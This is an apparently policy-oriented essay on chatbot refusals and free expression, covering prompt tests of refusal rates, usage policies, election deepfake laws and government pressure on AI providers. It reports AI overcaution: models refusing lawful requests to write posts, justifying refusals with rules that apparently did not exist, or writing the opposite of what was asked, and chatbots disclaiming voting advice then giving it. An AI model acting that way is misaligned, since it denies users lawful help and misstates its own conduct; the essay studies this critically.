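The two authors also tested the chatbots with 28 lawful prompts on subjects such as abortion, colonialism and the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. Ten prompts asked for the arguments people make for a position, and 18 asked for a Facebook post defending one. The authors discarded Coral's answers, which often argued the opposite of the requested position.

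The other five chatbots produced the requested text for 59% of prompts on average. AI21's did so for 93%, ChatGPT for 71%, Gemini and Pi for 46% each, and Claude for 36%. Most of the refused requests were for Facebook posts, and Claude refused all 18 of these. The responses also showed signs of bias. Four of the five chatbots would write a post in favor of transgender women competing in women's tournaments, but none would write one against.

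The evidence is anecdotal, as the authors say, because they submitted only 28 prompts, once each. It also doesn't show whether the written policies caused the refusals. When the authors ran their prompts through OpenAI's tool for checking content against its policies, it flagged one, although ChatGPT had refused eight. The Oversight Board found a similar gap in its July 2026 study, in which models justified refusals by citing rules that, as far as the Board could tell, did not exist. If refusals come from training that only loosely follows the written policy, rewriting the policy may not change much.

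### Eight models in 2025

In October 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues published a larger study, *"That Violates My Policies"*. They scored eight models on 27 questions, for a maximum of 66 points. The questions covered each company's stated commitment to free speech, its openness about training, its terms and policies, its transparency toward users, and its support for things such as AI literacy programs and minority languages. The researchers filled in the questionnaire themselves and invited the companies to comment.

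A new prompt test accounted for 16 of the 66 points. Each model received 64 prompts, 24 asking for arguments and 40 asking for Facebook posts. An answer that contradicted the request counted as a refusal, but one that complied and added counterarguments did not.

| Model | Total score | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All prompts | Same company, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 65.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
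| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 60.3% | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 58.6% | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 58.4% | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 57.9% | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 45.8% | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 31.5% | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 21.9% | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

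Google and Anthropic roughly doubled their acceptance rates. The results are not fully comparable, because the 2024 test used free chatbots on the web, while the 2025 test used newer models through their APIs and included more prompts. But the mix of arguments and posts was nearly the same in both years, and a check of 12 prompts per model found no significant difference between web and API access. A rise from 46% to 91% is too large for these differences in testing to explain. However, all prompts were in English, and the tests covered only the first answer to each.

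The ranking is less solid than the acceptance rates. Grok ranks first because of the category for terms and policies. xAI scored 11 of 16 points there, even though it had no hate-speech or disinformation rules to assess, and no other company scored more than seven. Without that category, Grok would rank fourth, behind GPT-5, Llama 4 and Gemini. The score also does not measure how a model handles illegal requests. Within months, X users were using Grok to make the sexualized images that the Commission is now investigating.

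A model can fail to give users what they ask for without refusing. In *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, a companion chapter, Princeton researchers Greene and Shapiro (2025) generated opinion questions from news headlines and asked models to argue each side. No model refused. But when they asked for social media posts answering "no" to questions on 19 issues, both GPT and DeepSeek wrote a "yes" post 22% of the time. When they asked for "yes" posts, GPT wrote a "no" post 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%. GPT was especially unlikely to write a requested post if it argued against free speech.

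### Misinformation rules and the 2026 criteria

The written policies improved much less than the models did. For misinformation, the 2025 study checked six things:

1. Does the policy define misinformation or disinformation?
2. Does it name the harm it is meant to prevent?
3. Does it state an aim that Article 19 recognizes?
4. Has the company publicly considered ways to prevent the harm without restricting speech?
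5. Has it identified the least intrusive one?
6. Has it shown that the measure works?

Pi's old ban on "content that may spread misinformation" fails all six. A ban on false dates, places or requirements for voting that included the reason "because they can stop people from voting" would pass the first three. Whether it passed the last three would depend on evidence, such as whether a chatbot could prevent the harm just as well by supplying the right date.

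Of the seven companies with misinformation rules in 2025, four received credit for a definition. None identified the harm behind everything it banned, and none clearly stated a legitimate aim. Part of the improvement since 2024 comes from more lenient scoring. The researchers accepted definitions they described as broad and general. They also gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI full marks on the last three checks for public statements and technical reports about reducing refusals, although the policies contained no such analysis. Refusing less often is welcome, but it doesn't show that a particular ban is the least intrusive option.

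Calvet-Bademunt developed these checks into *AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law* (2026), a position paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference. It covers only misinformation and disinformation and proposes "concrete, checkable criteria" that engineers can use when drafting rules and enforcement guidance. The criteria follow the three-part test. The faults he found in eight leading providers' policies, as they stood on 21 January 2026, correspond to its parts: vague prohibitions (clarity), poorly specified harms (legitimate aim) and little discussion of milder alternatives (necessity).

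Some of the wording he criticized in 2024 has changed. By mid-2025 Google was telling users not to engage in "hatred or hate speech," which is no clearer than before. It had also added exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, but the researchers found these too loose to count. Anthropic's list of protected traits still ended with "any other identifying trait." The later study did not include Inflection, Cohere or AI21 Labs. A separate comparison of five providers, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), also describes the use policies of Google, xAI and DeepSeek as "much more minimal and broad" than the others. The general complaint about vagueness therefore still held at the start of 2026, but the 2024 quotations no longer reliably reflect current policy. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a review of misinformation rules published in November, still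 cites the 2024 analysis as evidence that leading policies fall short.

### Should companies follow human-rights standards?

Calvet-Bademunt concedes that human-rights law does not bind companies, and that the law may even protect their power to moderate. But he argues that firms with so much influence over public debate have a special responsibility, and that because users will challenge their decisions anyway, they would be wise to have a recognized standard to cite. He and Mchangama add that vague rules make a company easier for a government to pressure. ECNL (2025), a European nonprofit law center, takes a position between his and the companies', accepting that platforms may set stricter rules than human-rights norms require, but only within limits.

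Voluntary commitments may change little. Su (2022) reviews criticism that human-rights law has been ineffective in AI governance and is open to co-optation, and recommends "tempered expectations." The 2025 scores give this view some support. Google, Meta and OpenAI each earned five of six points for their stated commitment to free speech, but only three or four of 16 for their terms and policies. Commitments can also lapse. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama cited the "constitution" that Anthropic used to train Claude, which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), the revised version no longer incorporates such texts.

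He also concedes that companies have reasons to be strict. They have their own freedom of expression and reputations to protect, and it is unclear whether Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, covers text that a chatbot writes. He thinks none of this should prevent a robust free-speech policy. He mostly asserts this about liability without answering the problem, because a company that can't predict which answers will bring a lawsuit has good reason to avoid whole subjects. On the companies' own freedom of expression, nobody expects a newspaper's editorial line to pass the three-part test, but he replies that readers have many newspapers, while a few AI companies with similar rules leave users little choice.

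That reply depends on the market, and he concedes only that its future was unclear in 2024 and that policymakers still had time to secure competition. Users seem to have had choices even then, since AI21's chatbot accepted 93% of the prompts in his own data. In 2025 three models accepted 95% or more, so someone whose prompt Claude refused could use another model. Switching is harder when the assistant is built into an email program, so the Gmail example supports common standards better than any standalone chatbot does. By November 2025 he and Mchangama were asking regulators to seek a plurality of models. A low common minimum, with companies free to differ above it, would fit both positions.

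Calvet-Bademunt agrees that a chatbot's private answer differs from a public post, and uses the difference to argue for looser rules. He and his colleagues also admit that it is uncertain how far human-rights standards on expression apply to private conversations with a machine. But the refusals are concentrated in requests for Facebook posts, which people presumably want to publish. He has stressed the danger of AI controlling what information people can reach, for instance in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025). In 2025 the six American and French models answered every request for arguments, so that danger had largely gone for these models on these topics.

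The remaining refusals were of requests to ghostwrite posts, which users can still write themselves. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama object that such refusals limit users' autonomy and treat widely held views as unacceptable. In a 2023 poll, 69% of Americans said transgender athletes should compete only on teams matching their birth gender. In January 2024, no chatbot would write a Facebook post defending that position. Facebook can remove posts that break its rules.

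## Election deepfakes and government pressure on chatbots

Before the 2024 elections, Věra Jourová, then a vice president of the European Commission, called deepfakes of politicians an atomic bomb that could change how people vote. In a Pew survey that September, 57% of American adults were very concerned about AI-driven election misinformation. *The AI Election Panic* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2025) argues that deepfakes did not have the feared effect on the elections, but that lawmakers were still legislating as if they had.

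Calvet-Bademunt argues that AI-made content had little effect on the 2024 elections, and that AI laws were not the reason, because few were in force. He also says that bans on political deepfakes cover satire and ordinary campaign speech. He concludes that states should repeal or revise the bans and that governments should rely on data access for researchers, media literacy, fact-checking, and existing fraud and defamation laws.

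The point about AI laws holds better for Europe than for the United States. In Europe, the AI Act's duties had not yet begun. The United States had no federal law, but by Calvet-Bademunt's count, 19 states had laws on AI in political campaigns by September 2024. He does not compare those states with the others, so he cannot rule out that the laws deterred some people.

### The robocall and the Slovak recording

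In January 2024, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Neither the fine nor the charges relied on a deepfake law, which supports Calvet-Bademunt's preference for using existing laws. But a New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant in June 2025, so the criminal charges no longer support that preference.

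The Slovak case is harder to interpret. Shortly before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake recording spread in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost. Calvet-Bademunt objects that people quickly debunked the clip, and that the alarm about it ignored Slovaks' distrust of institutions, pro-Russian sentiment and politicians who spread disinformation themselves. He is right that these complicate the story, but they make it impossible to show either that the recording decided the election or that it made no difference.

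### What the studies of 2024 counted

Calvet-Bademunt relies mainly on two pieces of research. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, searched for AI disinformation and deepfakes that went viral during the summer's European campaigns. They confirmed just 16 cases in the British general election, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The institute later found "far higher" though still moderate volumes in the US campaign, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

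In written evidence to the UK Parliament, the Alan Turing Institute gives two reasons for the small impact. AI-made falsehoods were few compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message. The fakes therefore hardened partisan divisions more than they won over undecided voters.

The other study, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, is by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton. They reviewed every case in a database that the magazine *WIRED* had compiled on AI in the year's elections. Half were not deceptive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan found that the deceptive fakes would usually have cost little to make without AI. This matters for policy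 because a law against AI fakes does not cover fakes made with Photoshop.

Both studies count only the deepfakes that somebody noticed, so they might miss fakes that spread in private messages. They are good evidence that deepfakes were not widespread, but they don't measure how many votes the known fakes changed, so finding no effect doesn't rule one out.

A deepfake could decide a close local election without its effect showing up in polls. Suppose 20,000 people vote for mayor, and a fake recording reaches 2,000 of them through neighborhood chat groups. If 5% of those listeners switch from one candidate to the other, one candidate loses 100 votes and the other gains 100, so the margin changes by 200 votes, or one percentage point. A poll of 1,000 voters, with a margin of error of about three points, would miss that change, and few towns have even a poll that large.

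Calvet-Bademunt concedes most of this. He writes that the conclusions might not apply to local elections or other countries, that they may need updating as the technology changes, and that missing data made AI's impact hard to assess. He still treats the limited impact as settled. He doesn't need to, because under the three-part test the government must have evidence of harm.

The researchers Calvet-Bademunt cites want more from governments than he does. In *Lessons Learned* (2025), Stockwell, who led the Turing Institute's work, calls for platforms to give researchers data on disinformation campaigns, as Calvet-Bademunt does. Stockwell also calls for measures to deter people from creating and sharing disinformation.

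### Elections and experiments since

A 2025 review by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, supports Calvet-Bademunt's view of deepfakes. They argue that voters are hard to persuade, that most people get little of their news from dubious sources, and that falsehoods were plentiful before AI made them easier to produce.

Fakes have nevertheless become more elaborate. In a follow-up on the 2025 elections, the Alan Turing Institute describes financial scams, attempts to lower turnout, and disinformation sophisticated enough to make debunking harder. It also reports attacks that plant false material for chatbots to pick up. Days before Ireland's presidential election that October, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She still won by a wide margin, though the fake may have lost her some votes.

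Chatbots can also persuade voters through conversation, without any forged video, a problem the April 2025 article hardly touches. In a *Nature* study of December 2025, Lin and colleagues had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the American experiment had more than 2,000 participants and that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. The scale measured how warmly people felt about a candidate, so the shift does not mean that 3.9% of them changed their vote.

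The participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect might not carry over to real politics. Outside an experiment, a campaign would first have to get its opponents to use its chatbot.

Ordinary chatbot use looks more benign. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters*, the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI research body, reports that people who used AI to look up political issues improved their knowledge about as much as people who searched the web.

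This makes it riskier to infer from the 2024 elections that AI in general has little influence on voters. It doesn't strengthen the case for deepfake bans, though, because a chatbot can persuade people without deepfakes.

### What the courts did with the bans

As of March 2025, California, Minnesota and Texas banned making or sharing election deepfakes under certain circumstances, and three more states were considering such bans. Calvet-Bademunt objects that these laws rely on vague terms and often lack exceptions for satire.

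Calvet-Bademunt's best example comes from California. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, published a mock campaign ad with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed one law banning the distribution of deceptive AI content about candidates around elections and another requiring large platforms to block or label it. Kohls sued, and in October a federal judge, John Mendez, said the first law acted "as a hammer instead of a scalpel" and suspended most of it.

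The law allowed parody if it carried a label, but the label had to be so large that it would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. Calvet-Bademunt suggests labeling in general as a milder alternative, but warns that it can raise its own constitutional problems and that bad actors can evade it. In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws. He held that the ban violated the First Amendment, and that Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, overrode the duties on platforms.

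Minnesota's law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake before an election with intent to "injure" a candidate or "influence" the result. Calvet-Bademunt points out that political speech is meant to influence results. Kohls challenged this law too, together with a state legislator, but in January 2025 another federal judge refused to suspend it. She found that Kohls's labeled parodies fell outside the law, which covers only fakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, and that the legislator had waited too long to ask for urgent relief.

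That ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and X brought its own challenge in April 2025. But the ruling weakens the objection about satire, at least for Minnesota, because the definition already excludes obvious jokes. The objection about intent still stands, because a realistic fake of a candidate taking a bribe and a realistic reenactment of something the candidate really said could both be made to influence an election, though only the first deceives anyone about the facts.

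### The Dutch warning and "woke AI"

In November 2025, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt shifted their focus from what people make with AI to what chatbots tell voters. They argue that a Dutch regulator and the Trump administration, though unlikely allies, were making much the same complaint that AI systems don't produce the political content officials think they should.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online tools that match people's opinions with party positions (*AP warns*, 2025). In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, whatever the user asked. One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. The two parties were Geert Wilders's far-right PVV (30%) and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA (25%), according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting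 aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Together, they went on to receive about 30% of the vote. The chatbots almost never suggested the Christian Democrats, who won 18 of the 150 seats.

The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) reports that Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy head, said chatbots "consistently fail" as voting aids. She urged voters not to use them this way. She also asked providers to prevent such use, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). In *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows*, Bertuzzi (2025) thought the findings that the regulator sent to the European Commission could expose the three companies to claims under the AI Act.

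The American measure is a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The order applies to government purchases and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

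Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt have two main objections to the Dutch position. They question why chatbots should have to be more neutral than the partisan newspapers and talk shows Europeans already read and watch. They also question how anyone could measure neutrality impartially.

The newspaper comparison doesn't fit what the regulator tested. A reader of a partisan newspaper usually knows its politics, whereas someone who tells a chatbot their opinions and asks which party fits them wants a match. If the chatbot names the PVV to a Christian Democrat, its answer is wrong by that person's own standard. Such errors are also easier to measure than neutrality in general, because the test needs only the user's opinions and the parties' positions. The test still involves judgment, since someone has to choose the questions and decide how much each one counts.

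They propose a market with many models built on different assumptions, including open-source ones, instead of a single officially balanced system. This makes sense as protection against state control, because a government finds it harder to capture 20 models than one. But it looks like a weak remedy for bad voting advice, since the Dutch test covered four competing chatbots and they converged on the same two parties. After tests of several leading chatbots in February and March 2026, Danish researchers concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice (University of Copenhagen, 2026).

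A later Tech Policy Press article, *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, proposes a middle course. Companies would have to write policies that limit bias and error in voting advice, and independent auditors would check the results. According to the article, Claude and ChatGPT often say they cannot give voting advice and then suggest a party anyway. Audits would catch this without the government choosing the answers, provided that the auditors were truly independent. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt would probably question whether they were.

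### Is a warning comparable to a mandate?

The comparison in the article's title depends on how much pressure a government puts on the company, which varies greatly from one official measure to another.

| Measure | What it demands | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch warning, October 2025 | Voters should not take chatbots' voting advice, and providers should prevent it | Nothing directly, but the Commission has the findings |
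| US order on "woke AI," July 2025 | Models sold to federal agencies must be truth-seeking and neutral | Government contracts |
| Missouri attorney general's letter, 2025 | OpenAI should answer for an unfavorable ranking of Trump | A possible lawsuit |
| US Federal Trade Commission proposal, July 2026 | Developers should not steer answers toward "ideological objectives" | A case for deceiving consumers |
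| Turkish court order, July 2025 | Users in Turkey should not see Grok's insults to President Erdoğan, Atatürk or religious values | A partial block |
| Chinese review | Answers must fit "core socialist values" | Permission to launch |

Telling voters that a product gives bad advice is not censorship, because it suppresses no answer. It resembles the counterspeech and public education that Calvet-Bademunt recommends against deepfakes. The request to providers goes further, since a company that followed it would block a lawful use. Sending the findings to the Commission goes further still, because the Commission can fine model providers. The article's comparison therefore holds for the referral, partly for the request, and not for the warning. The US order is also not a general mandate, but a company that wants federal customers may well prefer adjusting one model for everybody to maintaining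 two.

Government threats can affect chatbot companies even without regulation. FIRE, an American free-speech group where Mchangama is a senior fellow, says Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to OpenAI about a chatbot's ranking of presidents on antisemitism, which put Trump last. Bailey called the answer "objectively" wrong and cited Trump's relocation of the US embassy to Jerusalem. He never sued. FIRE says the letter no doubt put considerable pressure on OpenAI. That is plausible, but FIRE gives no evidence that OpenAI changed anything.

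The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, brought the same idea closer to regulation. A December 2025 executive order directed it to explain how the ban on deceptive practices applies when developers alter their models' answers to satisfy state laws. On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). EFF, a digital-rights group, notes that the proposal cites the "woke AI" order and asks the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

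The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), which Calvet-Bademunt's colleague Ashkhen Kazaryan signed, makes the legal case against the proposal. It argues that the First Amendment protects a model's output because developers exercise editorial discretion when they choose training material and shape the model's behavior, and that users have a right to receive that output. The FTC may punish concrete, falsifiable claims in advertising, such as an invented test score for a chatbot. But a slogan about helpful answers, next to a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, does not guarantee that the model has no political slant. To enforce the proposal, the FTC would have to decide which answers to contested questions are true and which are ideological.

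According to the comments, even non-binding guidance chills speech, because companies facing liability will tune their systems to suit whichever administration is in power. This is the best defense of the Dutch comparison, since a regulator's informal view can matter when a fine might follow. But the FTC was describing how it might use its own powers against developers, while the Dutch authority was mainly addressing voters a week before an election.

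Calvet-Bademunt widened the argument in an October 2026 article for The Conversation. He argues that foreign governments may shape the answers Americans get from chatbots, because many technology companies apply the same policies worldwide. He cites a survey that found about one in five American voters had asked chatbots about elections and politics. He accepts that governments should tackle real harms such as cyberattacks and sexualized images of children.

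There is some evidence that government influence on chatbots crosses borders. When the Oversight Board asked models for opinions on governments, the models were more likely to say that people should not protest if the government was restrictive. But the Board warns that a model's responses give only clues about its training, so the pattern could come from company policy, the text the model learned from, or caution about users' safety in those countries.

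### China as the worst case

In April 2025, Calvet-Bademunt cited China as an example of a government using AI regulation as a weapon. Officials there review models for agreement with "core socialist values," which leads to censorship. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register its model. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers prepare at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also need at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. A model therefore can't pass by avoiding politics altogether and has to discuss it in an acceptable way.

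The think tank's 2025 prompt test fits this picture, since only the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, refused any requests for arguments.

The Chinese example has some force as a warning about vague powers, but the EU is far from having such a system. The AI Act has no list of political questions that a model must refuse, and no official approves a chatbot's opinions before launch. A European government that wanted the Chinese system would have to pass new laws and get them past the courts, even with a vague clause on systemic risk already in place.

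Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, are more worried that China is exporting its approach. That complicates their advice to Europe to promote open models, because DeepSeek and Qwen are open, and products built on them may also avoid certain questions. However, developers can retrain open models to correct this. In 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to answer questions that the original avoided, and published the result.
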